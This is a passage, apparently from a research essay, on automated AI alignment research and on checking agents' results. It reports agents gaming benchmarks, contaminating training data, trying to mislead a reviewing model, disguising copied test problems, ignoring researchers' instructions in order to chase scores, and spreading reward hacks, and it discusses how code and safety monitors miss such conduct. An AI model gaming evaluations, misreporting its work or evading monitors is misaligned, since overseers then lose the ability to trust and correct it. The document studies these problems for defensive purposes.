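Chen and colleagues searched for cheating after each August run. A model read the full record of an agent's work on each method, including its reasoning, and rated how suspicious each section was on a scale from 1 to 5. A method was flagged if any section was rated 4 or above, whether or not the attempt to cheat had worked. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged record and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

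| Type of cheating | Cases |
|---|---|
| Re-running an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Building training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Trying to mislead the model that reviewed proposals | 8 |

The counts for each type add up to 44 because some of the 39 cases belong to more than one type. An agent that kept re-running its method described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, and it was not one of the reported winners.

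A monitor can count only the cheating it detects, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum. Even at that rate, a run of 150 methods would contain about four cases. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that deliberately sabotaged its research would be harder to catch.

Agents cheat far more often in some other environments. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with shortcuts planted in the data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a typical value for each instead of learning a pattern that would apply to new ones. In another, the public test contained near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could consistently beat 50% only by fitting the particular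 labels in the public test.

AI judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, the model used for the April agents, had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Warning the agents against such shortcuts reduced the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and asking them to assess whether each experiment was valid made no detectable difference.

It is debatable whether all of this is cheating, because in half of the runs the agents were instructed only to get a high public score, and using an identifier that comes with the data is a natural way to do that. The results were still unsound. On the coin-flip task, runs that the judges classed as hacking lost a median of 25 points of accuracy on fresh data, compared with half a point for the other runs.

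The difference between 57.1% and 2.4% is probably largely due to the set-up. Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task and left the public test labels where agents could read them. Chen and colleagues hid the test questions, had a monitor approve the code before training and used a newer model. Their low figure is encouraging evidence for those safeguards, but it may not apply to a laboratory that gives agents more freedom.

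Rank and colleagues' agents had web access, and the benchmark questions were easy to find. In an audit of newly tested agents, an AI judge flagged 23 cases of training on test questions or material derived from them. Twelve came from 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6. In one of them, the agent renamed functions from the test problems, apparently to disguise them. Because Opus 4.6 also scored highest, Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower and had no flagged cases, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

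Some contamination was probably accidental, but it inflates the score just as much as deliberate contamination does. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a portion of one benchmark's public files that is labelled "train" but holds the test data.

### Score-chasing at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety non-profit, has seen parts of its own automated research turn into score-chasing. Typically, four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, which a hidden evaluation scores for a shared leaderboard. To see what an agent is doing, the team copies its conversation partway through and asks the copy about its goals. The copy could lie, so its answers are weak evidence by themselves, but the team can compare them with what the agent submitted.

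In one run, the agents looked for ways to teach a model a set of invented concepts. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the mid-run questions revealed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly against the hidden evaluation. A third had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row.

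Score-chasing was much worse in a run where an AI judge graded an essay. The agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied from one reading to the next, so they kept resubmitting the same text and waiting for a high score. The team told them to return to doing good research, but the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. The task may have encouraged this, because it required them to argue for a fixed conclusion.

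In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests and used those to improve their methods. They did much the same when the team repeated the run.

Three case studies can't establish a general rule, but one agent's behavior in a repeat of the essay task fits the same pattern. The agent restarted with an empty memory and began gathering real evidence, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to optimizing its score.

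### Cheating can spread between agents

Agents that can see one another's work may also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass that test and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

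Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. This may be because an agent can learn even from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Warnings worked better before the earlier cheat had been accepted. When another agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

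Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

The August agents also shared a leaderboard and could read one another's code. Chen and colleagues searched for cheating only after each run, so a lucky re-run could appear on the leaderboard as a success while other agents were still working. Vaid's agents copied most under roughly these conditions.

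Copying may be less common in research than in Vaid's experiments, where honest agents had no way to pass. A research agent can usually raise its score legitimately. Copying may also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

That good behaviour may not extend to other Claude models. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues also found that agents built on small open models could induce reward hacking in stronger commercial models, and that hacks could survive when a system combined several candidate solutions.

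### Luck without cheating

Most of the cheating in August consisted of re-running a method until it scored well by chance. Searching through many different methods benefits from luck in much the same way, even if every agent follows the rules.

Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that it would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is:

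√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points

Suppose that agents try 150 methods, all with a true accuracy of 70%. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.65 standard errors, or 3.8 points, too high. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, this adds 0.19 to the PGR of a method that is no better than the other 149.

The bonus grows slowly with the number of methods, from 2.2 points for the best of 10 to 4.9 points for the best of 1,500. Enlarging the test to 10,000 questions would reduce the bonus for the best of 150 to 1.2 points.

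The errors are not independent in practice, because all the methods answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain many easy questions, every method's score rises, which doesn't help any of them win. Luck affects the ranking only through questions that some methods get right and others get wrong. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

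The same level of agreement can be put into the example above. If two methods differ on 15% of questions, the correlation ρ between the errors in their scores is given by:

1 − ρ = 0.15 / (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.36

The winner's average bonus is multiplied by the square root of this number, 0.60, so it falls from 3.8 points to 2.3, or 0.11 PGR. With 95% agreement it would be 1.3 points, or 0.07 PGR. Methods that train the same student on the same data probably agree more often than image classifiers with different designs, so the lower figures are probably more realistic for the agents. The bonus is also smaller if some methods really are better than others, because part of the winner's lead then reflects a real difference.

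Random seeds add another kind of luck, which a larger test can't remove. Two training runs of the same method with different seeds produce slightly different models, and one may truly be better. It is sensible to choose that one if the goal is a good model, but its score is misleading as evidence for the method, because the next person to use the method can't expect an equally good seed.

This selection effect is too small to explain the agents' lead in April, but it could easily change the ranking of methods with similar scores, such as Overlap Density (0.75) and EM Posterior (0.78).

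### Why repeated scoring uses up a test set

These estimates all assume that someone chose the 150 methods before seeing any scores. But research agents use each score to decide what to try next, a practice called adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of how to keep conclusions valid in this setting. *The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) explains that machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because teams can submit models repeatedly and see each one's score on the same hidden data.

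In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an extreme case. A competitor who knows nothing about a test of yes-or-no questions submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept sheets are right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the vote adds up those small advantages. On a test of 1,000 questions, the expected scores are roughly as follows.

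| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 54% | 59% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

The general bounds show the same contrast. Let k be the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. For one method chosen in advance, the probability that its score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k such methods, the probability that any score is wrong by that much is at most k times larger:

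P(any error > ε) ≤ 2k e^(−2ε²n)

The exponential term falls so quickly that a slightly larger ε offsets a much larger k, so the largest error grows only like √(log k / n). But if each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k / n). Going from 150 to 15,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by about 1.4 and the second by 10.

An analyst can get a misleadingly high score without trying to game the test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, all with random labels. The analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. The score was inflated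 because the analyst used the test set both to choose the variables and to measure the result.

One remedy is to give competitors less feedback. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism, competitors see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. Each submission depends on the feedback so far, so limiting the possible histories of feedback also limits the methods a competitor could submit. For example, 150 yes-or-no answers have about 10⁴⁵ possible histories, but only about 10¹⁵ if exactly ten of the answers are "yes". Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed methods to every submission that could arise from the limited set of histories. They prove that the error in the best score grows at most like (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the competitor uses.

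Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares each result on the training data and on the test data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst receives an answer with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer is exponential in n, provided the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false 63%.

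*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when competitors hold several accounts, the Ladder needs test data in proportion to the number of accounts. If nine parallel agents each had a separate record of their best score and pooled what they learned, they would need about nine times as much test data for the same guarantee. A single record for the whole team would avoid the increase.

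Human researchers have rarely come close to the worst case. Benjamin Recht, one of Mania's co-authors, had earlier worked with another group to build new test sets for two popular image benchmarks after almost a decade of heavy use. Mania and colleagues report that this group found little or no overfitting from repeated use, and that models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones. One likely reason is that the models are similar to each other. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who ask only whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are also, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

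A large test set also helps. One of those benchmarks, ImageNet, has 50,000 test images. Mania and colleagues calculate that this is enough to score about 257,000 models chosen in advance, with at least a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. On a test of 1,000 questions, a single score near 70% will be off by more than one point about half the time.

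The April agents used their test set much more aggressively than most people use benchmarks. They had unlimited submissions, and changing one answer to see whether the score moves is more like Blum and Hardt's attack than ordinary research. The August agents could not probe individual questions, but each score still guided what they tried next. The good record of human benchmarks is therefore a better reason to trust the August scores than the April ones. To measure how much luck and feedback inflated either group's scores, researchers need data that played no part in the agents' search.

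## Checks that work when there is a score

Wen and colleagues had held back the maths and coding datasets. They applied two of the finished chat methods to these datasets, adjusting settings such as the learning rate but not adding or removing parts of either method.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. According to Anthropic's April summary, the coding figure is still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the strong student's predictions before any training, which are much weaker on code than on maths.

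These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely fitted the chat test questions, because a lucky seed or a label extracted from the scoring server doesn't help on a different dataset. But the evidence covers only two methods, and every task asks for a choice between two answers. The transfer scores may also be slightly too high if the team used the new test questions to choose the settings.

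### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed shortcuts

The agents' shortcuts on maths and coding had passed the out-of-distribution tests. Such a test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data, and the harder problems did not change what these shortcuts relied on.

Correct solutions to a maths problem all reach the same answer while wrong ones often differ, so trusting the most common answer can work on hard problems too. A model's coding style also remains recognizable on harder programming problems. Both shortcuts depended on how the team collected the solutions, and the team probably used the same method for both test sets.

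The transfer tests avoid this problem because the agents developed the two methods on chat data, where they could not have learned the quirks of the maths and coding solutions. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several domains to work on and then testing their ideas on new datasets.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the team used Anthropic's training system and a dataset of preferences between helpful replies. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

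Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. The company's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", while the technical post identifies it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The technical post is more reliable here because it names the method and explains how it failed. The method that scored 0.97 therefore remains untested at this scale.

EM Posterior uses the strong model's predictions as a prior, and on Sonnet 4 that prior was too weak. In the earlier example, a prior of 0.8 for reply A outweighed the label B from a teacher that was right 60% of the time. With a prior of 0.52, the probability that A is better would be only 0.42, so the label would stay B.

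Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the base model's knowledge. They had asked it to answer immediately with A or B, and had not tried letting it reason first or scoring the full replies. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents' methods work on large models in general. It does suggest measuring the signal a method depends on before starting a full training run, which takes far more compute. The same check might have predicted the second method's failure on coding.

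### Hidden benchmarks and Petri audits

In August, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each alignment failure hidden from the agents. Each hidden benchmark had to test the same cause of the failure with different material. A model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because someone tells it to, so the hidden deception benchmark also had to involve pressure.

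Some of these benchmarks were further from the agents' task than others. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested a model using tools, while for power seeking it used unseen games from a collection the agents were already optimising on. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

A separate jailbreak experiment shows that methods can fail this kind of test. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a single benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was close to zero for every team. The main August methods probably transferred better because they had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once.

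Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, which made it a validation set. The chosen method still needs a fresh test, because the highest of several scores tends to be too high. For example, if three methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, the benchmark has 200 questions and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.7 points too high on average.

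Petri provided a separate check, since the team had not used it to select these methods. Each audit lasted one, three or five turns, and the judge rated the worst behaviour in it. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every combination of conversation length and type of failure.

The audits could also contradict the benchmark scores. One deception method near the bottom of the leaderboard had a positive score, but its Petri rating was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. Petri was no longer an independent test in the week-long runs on larger models or the Opus 4.8 trial, because the agents were optimising their Petri scores directly.

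The team also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvements on the hidden benchmarks persisted, and the trained models scored at least as safe on Petri as their untrained versions. The original models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had no more than about 33 billion.

### Frozen descriptions and ablations

New data can show that a method works without showing why. The short papers that the August agents wrote before training help check their explanations. The system stored each paper under a permanent identifier and later published the same text with the score, so an agent could not change its explanation after seeing the result.

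An explanation written in advance can still be wrong. With roughly 150 methods per failure, one will score highest whether or not its paper correctly explains why it works. The rules also barred agents from claiming any outcome, so a result could hardly contradict the paper. A stricter check would require agents to make a prediction, such as which part of the method matters most and how far the score should fall without it.

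Researchers can test such a prediction with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a method and measure the result again. The winning deception method pairs false claims with true ones, so they could leave out the true claims and check whether the model starts rejecting true statements.

Wen and colleagues report that their agents usually ran extensive ablations and removed most of the parts that did nothing. In August, methods became more complex and scored higher as the runs went on. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed, so some of the added parts may have contributed nothing.

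Chen and colleagues' sycophancy experiments with restricted ingredients measure how much the whole search depends on an ingredient. To find out which part of a finished method accounts for its performance, researchers instead have to remove parts from that method and retrain with several seeds.

### Isolated data and code monitors

In August, the hidden data belonged to a separate user account, and the agents' processes had no permission to read it. This protection doesn't depend on the agents' honesty or on another model's judgement. But the agents knew the names of the public benchmarks that determined their scores, so they could still imitate a benchmark's format.

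Besides the monitor that looked for forbidden training data, a second monitor compared the code with the paper. It rejected the method if the code and paper differed materially or if the paper omitted something needed to reproduce the method. Approval applied only to that exact code, and the scorer rejected any unapproved code.

Comparing a paper with its code is hard for current models. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from public code repositories and reproduction studies. The best of 22 models found 46.7% of them. In a closer review of three models, most of the mismatches the better two reported were correct, so their main problem was missing others. They had the most trouble with important steps that appear in the code but not in the paper, which is one of the things the August monitor had to catch.

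More elaborate checkers do better. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses some agents to look for the paper's claims in the code and others to look for the code's important steps in the paper. With GPT-5.4, this method found 80% of the same mismatches, compared with 59% for a single agent. 94% of the method's reports were correct. Liu and colleagues still want people to make the final judgement.

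The August papers were short and each described one training program, so the monitor's task was probably easier than these benchmarks, but some agents were trying to mislead it. A laboratory can test its own monitor by planting mismatches in approved code and counting how many the monitor finds.

### Re-implementation from instructions

*Beyond the Text* (2026) points out that code can reproduce a result without following the stated method, and that inspecting the code does not verify the result. A separate agent can test both the result and the code's match to the method by writing new code from the description alone.

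*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) does this for social-science studies. Agents receive a summary of the methods, the original data and empty versions of the results tables, but may not look at the original code or paper. One audit checks whether an agent broke this rule. Another looks for results typed into the program instead of calculated from the data. Researchers inspect suspicious runs and repeat them if information has leaked.

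If a second agent re-implements a training method from its description and the new version scores about as well as the original, the gain probably doesn't depend on an undocumented trick or a lucky bug. If it scores much worse, the description may be incomplete, the second agent may have made a mistake, or the original gain may have come from something other than the stated method. Someone then has to compare the two programs to find out which. Re-implementation can't reveal a fault in the scorer or the data, since both versions use the same ones.

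In a stricter system, the first agent would submit instructions, a second agent would implement them, and only the second agent's code would receive a score. This would remove the reward for undocumented tricks, but every attempt would be more expensive, and some good ideas would fail because the second agent misunderstood them.

### Is a monitor from the same family independent?

In August, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code and reviewed the records flagged for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in Petri. Models from the same company therefore did most of both the research and the checking.

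Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are too generous when they review work they produced in the same conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code written to follow a malicious instruction. The bias is fairly easy to avoid, because it largely disappears when the model reviews the work in a new conversation, even if the prompt says that the same model wrote it.

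A new conversation doesn't remove mistakes that come from shared training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using another developer's model sounds like the obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may help less than expected. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is:

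p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a checker that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages within and across model families, using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations. The rate at which models accepted the same false claims fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another method it rose slightly. The models judged fixed factual claims, and their errors may be more closely correlated when one model reviews another's work.

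*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews more directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

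A separate Claude monitor is therefore a useful check, but its approval should count for less than approval from an equally accurate reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the agent's. These studies mostly concern honest mistakes. If an agent deliberately hid something, a monitor built on the same model could be a particularly poor choice, because the agent might predict what the monitor would notice. File permissions and stored true labels don't have this weakness.

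### From first score to acceptance

MDL Curriculum, which starts with the teacher's confident labels, is simple enough to show how the checks work together. A laboratory could test it in eight steps, starting with those that need fewer resources.

1. Before the first score, a person checks the data, the scorer and the human baselines, because a mistake there could survive every later step. The agent freezes its code and description, along with a prediction that the method will do clearly worse if the examples come in random order.

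2. When the score of 0.68 arrives, a monitor reads the agent's full record for repeated seeds, probing of individual answers and similar tricks. A person reads everything the monitor flags and a random sample of what it passes.

3. Someone other than the agent reruns the frozen code with ten new seeds and reports the average. They also retrain the teacher and the strong ceiling several times, since an error in either changes the PGR. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds and records of their runs, so outsiders often cannot repeat a run exactly.

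4. The laboratory tests the explanation. A fair control uses the same amount of training and the same learning rates but starts with a random half. Suppose the control scores 0.60. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, it is only 1.6 points less accurate. If the two students disagree on 15% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so it could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.4. If the control does equally well, the method may still be useful, but the explanation is wrong.

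5. A separate agent, preferably from another developer, re-implements the method from the written description. If the scores differ by more than the variation between seeds, a person compares the programs.

6. The laboratory fixes the method and its settings, then tests it once on new datasets. A person chooses these datasets, looking for ones whose answers come from a different source, so that the same shortcuts are unlikely to work. If the team uses the results to improve the method, it needs another new dataset for the final test.

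7. The team tries a larger pair of models. It first checks whether the teacher's confident labels are still more accurate than the others, because the method depends on this.

8. A person decides exactly what the laboratory will accept. If the method works on chat and maths but fails on coding, the accepted claim should cover only chat and maths. The person also has to judge whether success with a small teacher says anything about people supervising a far more capable AI, which none of these scores can settle.

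## Research that has no answer key

Stored true labels can show whether MDL Curriculum raises a student's accuracy, but someone has to judge whether a method that works with a small teacher would help people supervise a far more capable AI. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research depends heavily on such judgements. If AI agents take over the research, they could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for deploying a dangerous AI, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

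The argument concerns a plan in which developers build research agents and confirm that the agents aren't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents and human researchers then study how to align the next, more capable generation. They combine their results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new generation is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which help to assess the generation after them, and people hand over more of the work each time.

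This plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and concentrate on a failure that looks like success. Their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers can judge the safety of a powerful AI only from indirect evidence.
2. Interpreting that evidence involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
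3. If developers train agents to win human approval on those tasks, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers miss.
4. Errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research.
5. Developers can't safely discover the errors by deploying the AI and seeing what happens.

### Judging safety from indirect evidence

Researchers can't safely test a dangerous AI by deploying it, so they rely on indirect evidence. This includes honesty tests, signals from inside the network, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault.

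Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the original weak-to-strong paper, thinks researchers can measure alignment better than it seems. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he points out that PGR measures performance in weak-to-strong supervision, and that automated audits can score the behaviour of commercial models. Automated attacks can test control, the methods for limiting what an untrustworthy AI can do. He calls automated auditing very imperfect, but the best measure of alignment available and a useful guide for improving models.

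Agents can work to improve a score, but someone still has to judge whether the score tracks safety. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Leike and Cotra could both be right, because an imperfect audit can show that one model lies less than another without showing that either is safe enough to deploy.

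The second premise is narrower than the claim that alignment research is fuzzy. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down an exact rule for it, but people almost always get it right. A task is hard to supervise only if people's judgements are systematically wrong. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If they miss flaws independently, a majority will miss it only about 10% of the time. But if people in the field don't recognise this sort of flaw as a flaw, all nine will miss it, and adding more reviewers from the field won't help.

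Bowkis and colleagues give three examples of hard-to-supervise tasks: deciding how much evidence an indirect test provides about alignment, combining many related results into one estimate, and choosing which research directions deserve resources. To show that whole fields can misjudge such things, they cite the aether, the invisible medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Nearly all of them had assumed the aether existed, and the assumption was reasonable because every other wave they knew of needed a medium. That arguably makes the example more worrying.

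Leike has long held that checking is easier than producing, and in an earlier interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast he said this was true of many important tasks, including alignment research. The shadow evaluations of 2026 support him for current agents, since reviewers had little trouble finding serious faults in papers that took an agent days to produce. But those reviewers had already spent months on the same questions. Checking is easiest when a flaw is obvious once pointed out, as in a mathematical proof. It is much harder when the flaw is a questionable judgement about an experiment's relevance, which experts would disagree about even after someone pointed it out.

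### Errors that survive review

The third premise follows from how review works. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 50 errors that get through, 45 are subtle. If developers then train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid obvious errors but gets almost no signal about subtle ones. It may also learn to present weak work more persuasively, because that wins approval too.

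Human researchers also depend on approval from journals, employers and funders. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure on agents is greater, which is plausible because training changes an agent's parameters directly in response to the verdicts, but how much greater depends on the training. Developers could avoid rewarding persuasive mistakes by training mainly on tasks with automatic scores, as in the April experiment. However, that wouldn't directly teach an agent to make judgements that have no automatic score.

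Current models sometimes present failure as success. According to company figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. The developers caught these cases, so the figures aren't evidence that people can't detect misleading claims. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as tasks get harder to verify.

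The pressure to win approval is the first of their five reasons for thinking that AI errors will be harder to spot. Another is that agents may make mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, so the model being tested can see what the researchers are looking for. A careful reviewer could catch that file name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from details a reviewer would never think to check.

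Unfamiliar mistakes could also be an advantage. A human reviewer who shares an author's blind spots is a poor check on that author, and people probably share fewer blind spots with an AI than with one another. But the reviewer still has to look in the right place, and reviewers' habits come from experience with human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could measure which effect is larger. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. The result would depend on how closely the planted errors resembled natural ones.

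Volume is a third reason. In August the agents proposed 1,601 methods, each with a short paper. Reading them all at half an hour each would take one person about 20 working weeks. Reviewers with that much to read are likely to miss more, and a larger body of work has more room for hidden connections between results.

Agents may also come to rely on arguments that people can't follow, however long they spend on them. If agents start to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that optimises for it. People chose PGR, and its weaknesses are at least well known.

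The last reason is that AI research is likely to be more correlated than human research. Agents built from the same model share its parameters and training data, so they may all make the same mistake. This matters most when someone has to combine their results.

### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. All ten rely on the "persona selection model", the theory that a language model learns to imitate many characters and later training selects one of them. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

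Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that before reading the papers, an assessor thinks the AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each paper has a 0.8 chance of a favourable result if the AI is safe and a 0.4 chance if it is unsafe, and all ten results are favourable. If the papers are independent, the odds that the AI is unsafe are:

unsafe : safe = 0.4¹⁰ : 0.8¹⁰ = 1 : 1,024

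That is a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, every paper has a 0.8 chance of a favourable result whether or not the AI is safe. The odds become:

unsafe : safe = (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) : 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.101 : 1

The probability that the AI is unsafe is now about 9%, roughly 90 times higher, even though the ten papers and their results are the same. Adding more papers of the same kind hardly helps.

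| Favourable papers | Chance the AI is unsafe if papers are independent | Chance with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

The last column never falls below 9.1%, because papers that all depend on the assumption can't rule out that it is false. One more favourable paper of the same strength that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce the figure from 9.2% to 4.8%. Testing the assumption itself would reduce it further, to 1.1%, if the test lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%.

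An assessor can do this only after noticing the assumption. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others are harder to see because they come from the agents' training or from biases that the human reviewers share. Comparing papers two at a time may not be enough. Suppose papers A and B each have a 50% chance of being wrong, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers look unrelated, but the chance that all three are wrong is 25%, instead of the 12.5% it would be if all three were independent.

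The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably rely on the assumption that a model can't do "gradient hacking", which means deliberately influencing how training changes it. If a new model learns to do this, the conclusions of all those papers lose their support at the same time.

An assessor could avoid some of this by having an agent choose a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. These networks include only the connections that someone has thought of.

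Assessors could also trust AI research less. If they know that some of it is wrong but not which parts, they may give every paper little weight and stay close to their original opinion. The main harm would then be wasted research instead of false confidence. This response seems likely while people remain sceptical, but the right discount is hard to choose, because one that is sensible for a few papers can still leave assessors far too confident when agents produce hundreds. Suppose an assessor lets each paper shift the odds by a factor of only 1.1 instead of 2. Ten papers then shift the odds by a factor of 2.6, which is very cautious. A hundred papers shift them by a factor of almost 14,000, although under the shared assumption the correct factor could never exceed 10.

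### Can developers learn from their mistakes?

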